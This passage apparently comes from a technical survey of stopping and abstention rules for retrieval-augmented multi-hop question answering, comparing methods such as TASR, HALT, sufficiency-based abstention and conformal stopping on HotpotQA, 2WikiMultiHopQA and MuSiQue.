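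The system estimates the chance that an answer is right from the answer's first token. It measures the gap between the log-probabilities of the model's top two choices for that token, then converts the gap into a probability using results from 100 questions with known answers, with a separate conversion for each round. It doesn't use the model's own confidence ratings because those ratings were 5, the maximum, in 96.5% of rounds.

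One of their examples asks for the title of a 1979 Shakespeare film featuring the poet who wrote "Whale Nation".

| Passages read | Answer | Estimated chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Titus Andronicus (wrong) | 0.30 |
| 2 | The Tempest (right) | 0.81 |
| 3 | The Tempest (right) | 0.80 |

The threshold alone would have stopped the system at the first answer. Requiring the answer to repeat delayed the decision until the third passage and added one unnecessary round. This requirement doesn't catch a mistake the model repeats, as in the *Parasite* trace, where it answers "Seoul" both before and after the first search.

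The next table gives averages for three models on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each model call adds one passage.

| Rule | F1 | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Always three passages | 54.0% | 3.00 |
| TASR | 57.4% | 3.13 |
| Always five passages | 60.5% | 5.00 |
| Perfect stopping | 65.3% | 1.61 |

Most of the gain over using three passages came from one model, Gemma. Its F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose by 10.3 points, but it made 4.10 calls on average, so some of the improvement may come from reading more. On larger collections searched with BM25, the three models averaged 55.0% with TASR and 54.3% with three passages, and used almost the same resources. With a 550-billion-parameter Nemotron model, TASR mostly matched the results of using three passages and made slightly fewer calls.

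Kieback and colleagues chose their rule from 381 candidates using one model and dataset, then kept it unchanged in the other tests. Letting any one of several signals stop the search made the results worse. Each signal alone would stop the search in about half of all rounds, and either of two signals would stop it in about three-quarters, which is another case of the first-crossing problem.

TASR is simpler than most multi-round systems because it never writes a new query. It ranks the passages once and reveals them one at a time. However, it needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. Its estimate from the first token would also mean little for a long answer.

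### Checking each hop

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) replaces the overall score with a check on each hop. Before the search begins, a model lists the claims that the evidence must support. For *Parasite*, these would be that someone directed the 2019 film and that this person was born in a particular place. A 3-billion-parameter verifier compares every retrieved sentence with each claim, and the search stops only when every claim has a match. The film article in the first example would not be enough, however high its overall score.

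The verifier can still make mistakes. The system keeps the best match for each claim, so a false match remains for the rest of the search. The claims are also vague, because the model writes them before the search finds the director's name.

With a 3-billion-parameter search model, HALT cut the number of searches by 17% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 18% on HotpotQA and 2% on MuSiQue. Exact match stayed within a two-point margin in statistical tests. With claims taken from the datasets' own lists of supporting facts, the reductions rose to 37%, 45% and 20%, so better claims could cut many more searches. This model also used its whole budget on 78–88% of questions, which left a lot of room for reductions.

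A 7-billion-parameter version had the opposite problem and often stopped too early. Making it continue whenever a claim lacked a match raised exact match by 7.1 points on HotpotQA, 2.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 3.6 on MuSiQue. These gains are better evidence for the method than the savings, because they show that it improved the answers. But the system searched only a small pool that already contained the supporting passages, so continuing was unusually likely to succeed.

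Roh and Han also found that the verifier processed about 5,000 to 8,500 more tokens per question than it saved. Time per question still fell by 14% in a test on 100 HotpotQA questions, because checking many sentences in parallel is faster than generating text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) argues that no current method of making such decisions both takes less computation than it saves and is more accurate than a fixed rule.

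### Abstaining as the third choice

A system that shouldn't search again still has to choose between answering and abstaining. Pu separates these options, so the system can stop searching and give its best answer, or abstain if the evidence is inadequate and another search is unlikely to help.

The right choice depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, abstaining earns nothing and a search deducts 0.05. If the current answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so abstaining is better. Suppose also that another search has a 25% chance of producing an answer that is 90% likely to be right, and that the system abstains if the search fails. That answer would earn 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, so searching earns 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.15 and is the best choice. If the search had only a 5% chance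 of success, it would earn −0.01, and the system should abstain without searching.

Abstaining whenever the evidence is insufficient would throw away many right answers, as an earlier section explained. Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in a logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × label + w × confidence)).

The label is 1 for sufficient context and 0 for insufficient. The constants a, b and w come from fitting the formula to examples of right and wrong answers. The system answers if the score is above a threshold and abstains otherwise.

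For example, let a = −2, b = 1.5 and w = 3, with a threshold of 0.6.

| Context | Confidence | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 0.6 | 0.79 | Answer |
| Sufficient | 0.2 | 0.52 | Abstain |
| Insufficient | 0.9 | 0.67 | Answer |
| Insufficient | 0.5 | 0.38 | Abstain |

The system rejects the answer in the second row because the model probably hasn't worked it out properly from the evidence, and keeps the one in the third row, which a strict rule would discard.

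The sufficiency labels came from FLAMe, the smaller of the two raters described earlier. For open models, the researchers measured confidence by sampling 20 answers and asking the model five times whether each was correct. That many queries would be expensive with a commercial model, so they instead asked it for its two most likely answers and their probabilities.

Raising the threshold lowers *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers, and usually raises accuracy on those it does answer. On HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label improved accuracy over confidence alone at the same coverage, by more than 10% for Gemma 2 27B at the strictest settings and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. The label did not help Gemma on MuSiQue, where the regression gave it a weight of zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and Joren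 and colleagues suggest that its low confidence already identified most of the errors.

Their method makes one decision after a single retrieval. They note that the rater could also be used to decide whether to search again, but they didn't test this. Repeated checks would also bring back the first-crossing problem.

HALT's stopping signal can also help a system decide when to abstain. When Roh and Han switched from small pools to all of Wikipedia, their search model answered only 10.9% of HotpotQA questions correctly. Every claim had a match for just 6.4% of questions, but the model answered 39.1% of those correctly. A system that answered only those questions would be much more accurate, though it would leave almost all questions unanswered. This test used claims from the dataset's annotations, which a real system wouldn't have.

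### Stopping rules with statistical guarantees

*Conformal prediction* uses questions with known answers to set a threshold that keeps the error rate on new questions below a chosen limit. This works even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, as long as the new questions resemble the old ones.

*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to systems that search in rounds. In each round, the model produces 15 answers, and the system stops if they agree strongly enough. The method divides the permitted error among the rounds, so a total of 10% might be split, for example, into 2% for the first round, 3% for the second and 5% for the third. The full calculation also adjusts for how many questions are answerable in each round. This addresses the first-crossing problem directly, because the limit applies to the whole search.

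The system returns a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. With a 10% error limit, at least 90% of these sets should contain the right answer if the model produced it in any round, or the option "Can't Answer" if it never did. In tests on five datasets, the results met this target in nearly every case.

The table gives averages for Qwen3.5-9B over five error limits from 5% to 25%. Without early stopping, the system would use three rounds.

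| Dataset | Rounds | Answers in the set |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.53 | 5.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1.78 | 7.3 |
| HotpotQA | 2.56 | 10.8 |
| MuSiQue | 2.71 | 43.3 |

A set of 43 possible answers is of little use, even if one of them is usually right. GPT-4o-mini produced smaller sets, averaging 3.5 answers on HotpotQA but still about 20 on MuSiQue. The savings are also modest for a method that needs 15 answers per round.

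Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, don't control when the search agent stops, but remove doubtful claims from its response afterward. They score each claim by its similarity to the retrieved passages and keep those above a threshold. To set the threshold, they take the highest-scoring unsupported claim from each of 30 calibration responses and rank these scores from lowest to highest. For a 95% target, they multiply 31 by 0.95, round up to 30, and use the 30th score, which is the highest. A single high-scoring unsupported claim in the calibration set can therefore raise the threshold enough to remove many good claims.

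With GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, the share of non-empty responses in which every claim had support rose from 65.3% to 89.1%, but only 17.2% of responses kept any claims. Across two models and three datasets, the share of responses that kept any claims ranged from 17% to 60%. An empty response counts as fully supported, so a system can meet the target largely by returning empty responses.

Other methods guarantee a limit on the error rate no matter when the system stops. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) presents one that keeps a running total of the evidence that an answer is sufficient and stops when the total reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of a false stop. For a 5% limit, the total has to reach 20. The limit covers all checks together, so the system can check any number of times. The method applies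 to text generation, so a system that searches would need a measure of evidence suited to retrieved passages.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) studies models that reason at length and compares learned stopping rules with the smallest fixed budget that meets the same error limit. The same comparison would be useful for search. In Luo's audit, a fixed budget of three searches, which needs no judge, came within half a point of Search-R1's own accuracy.
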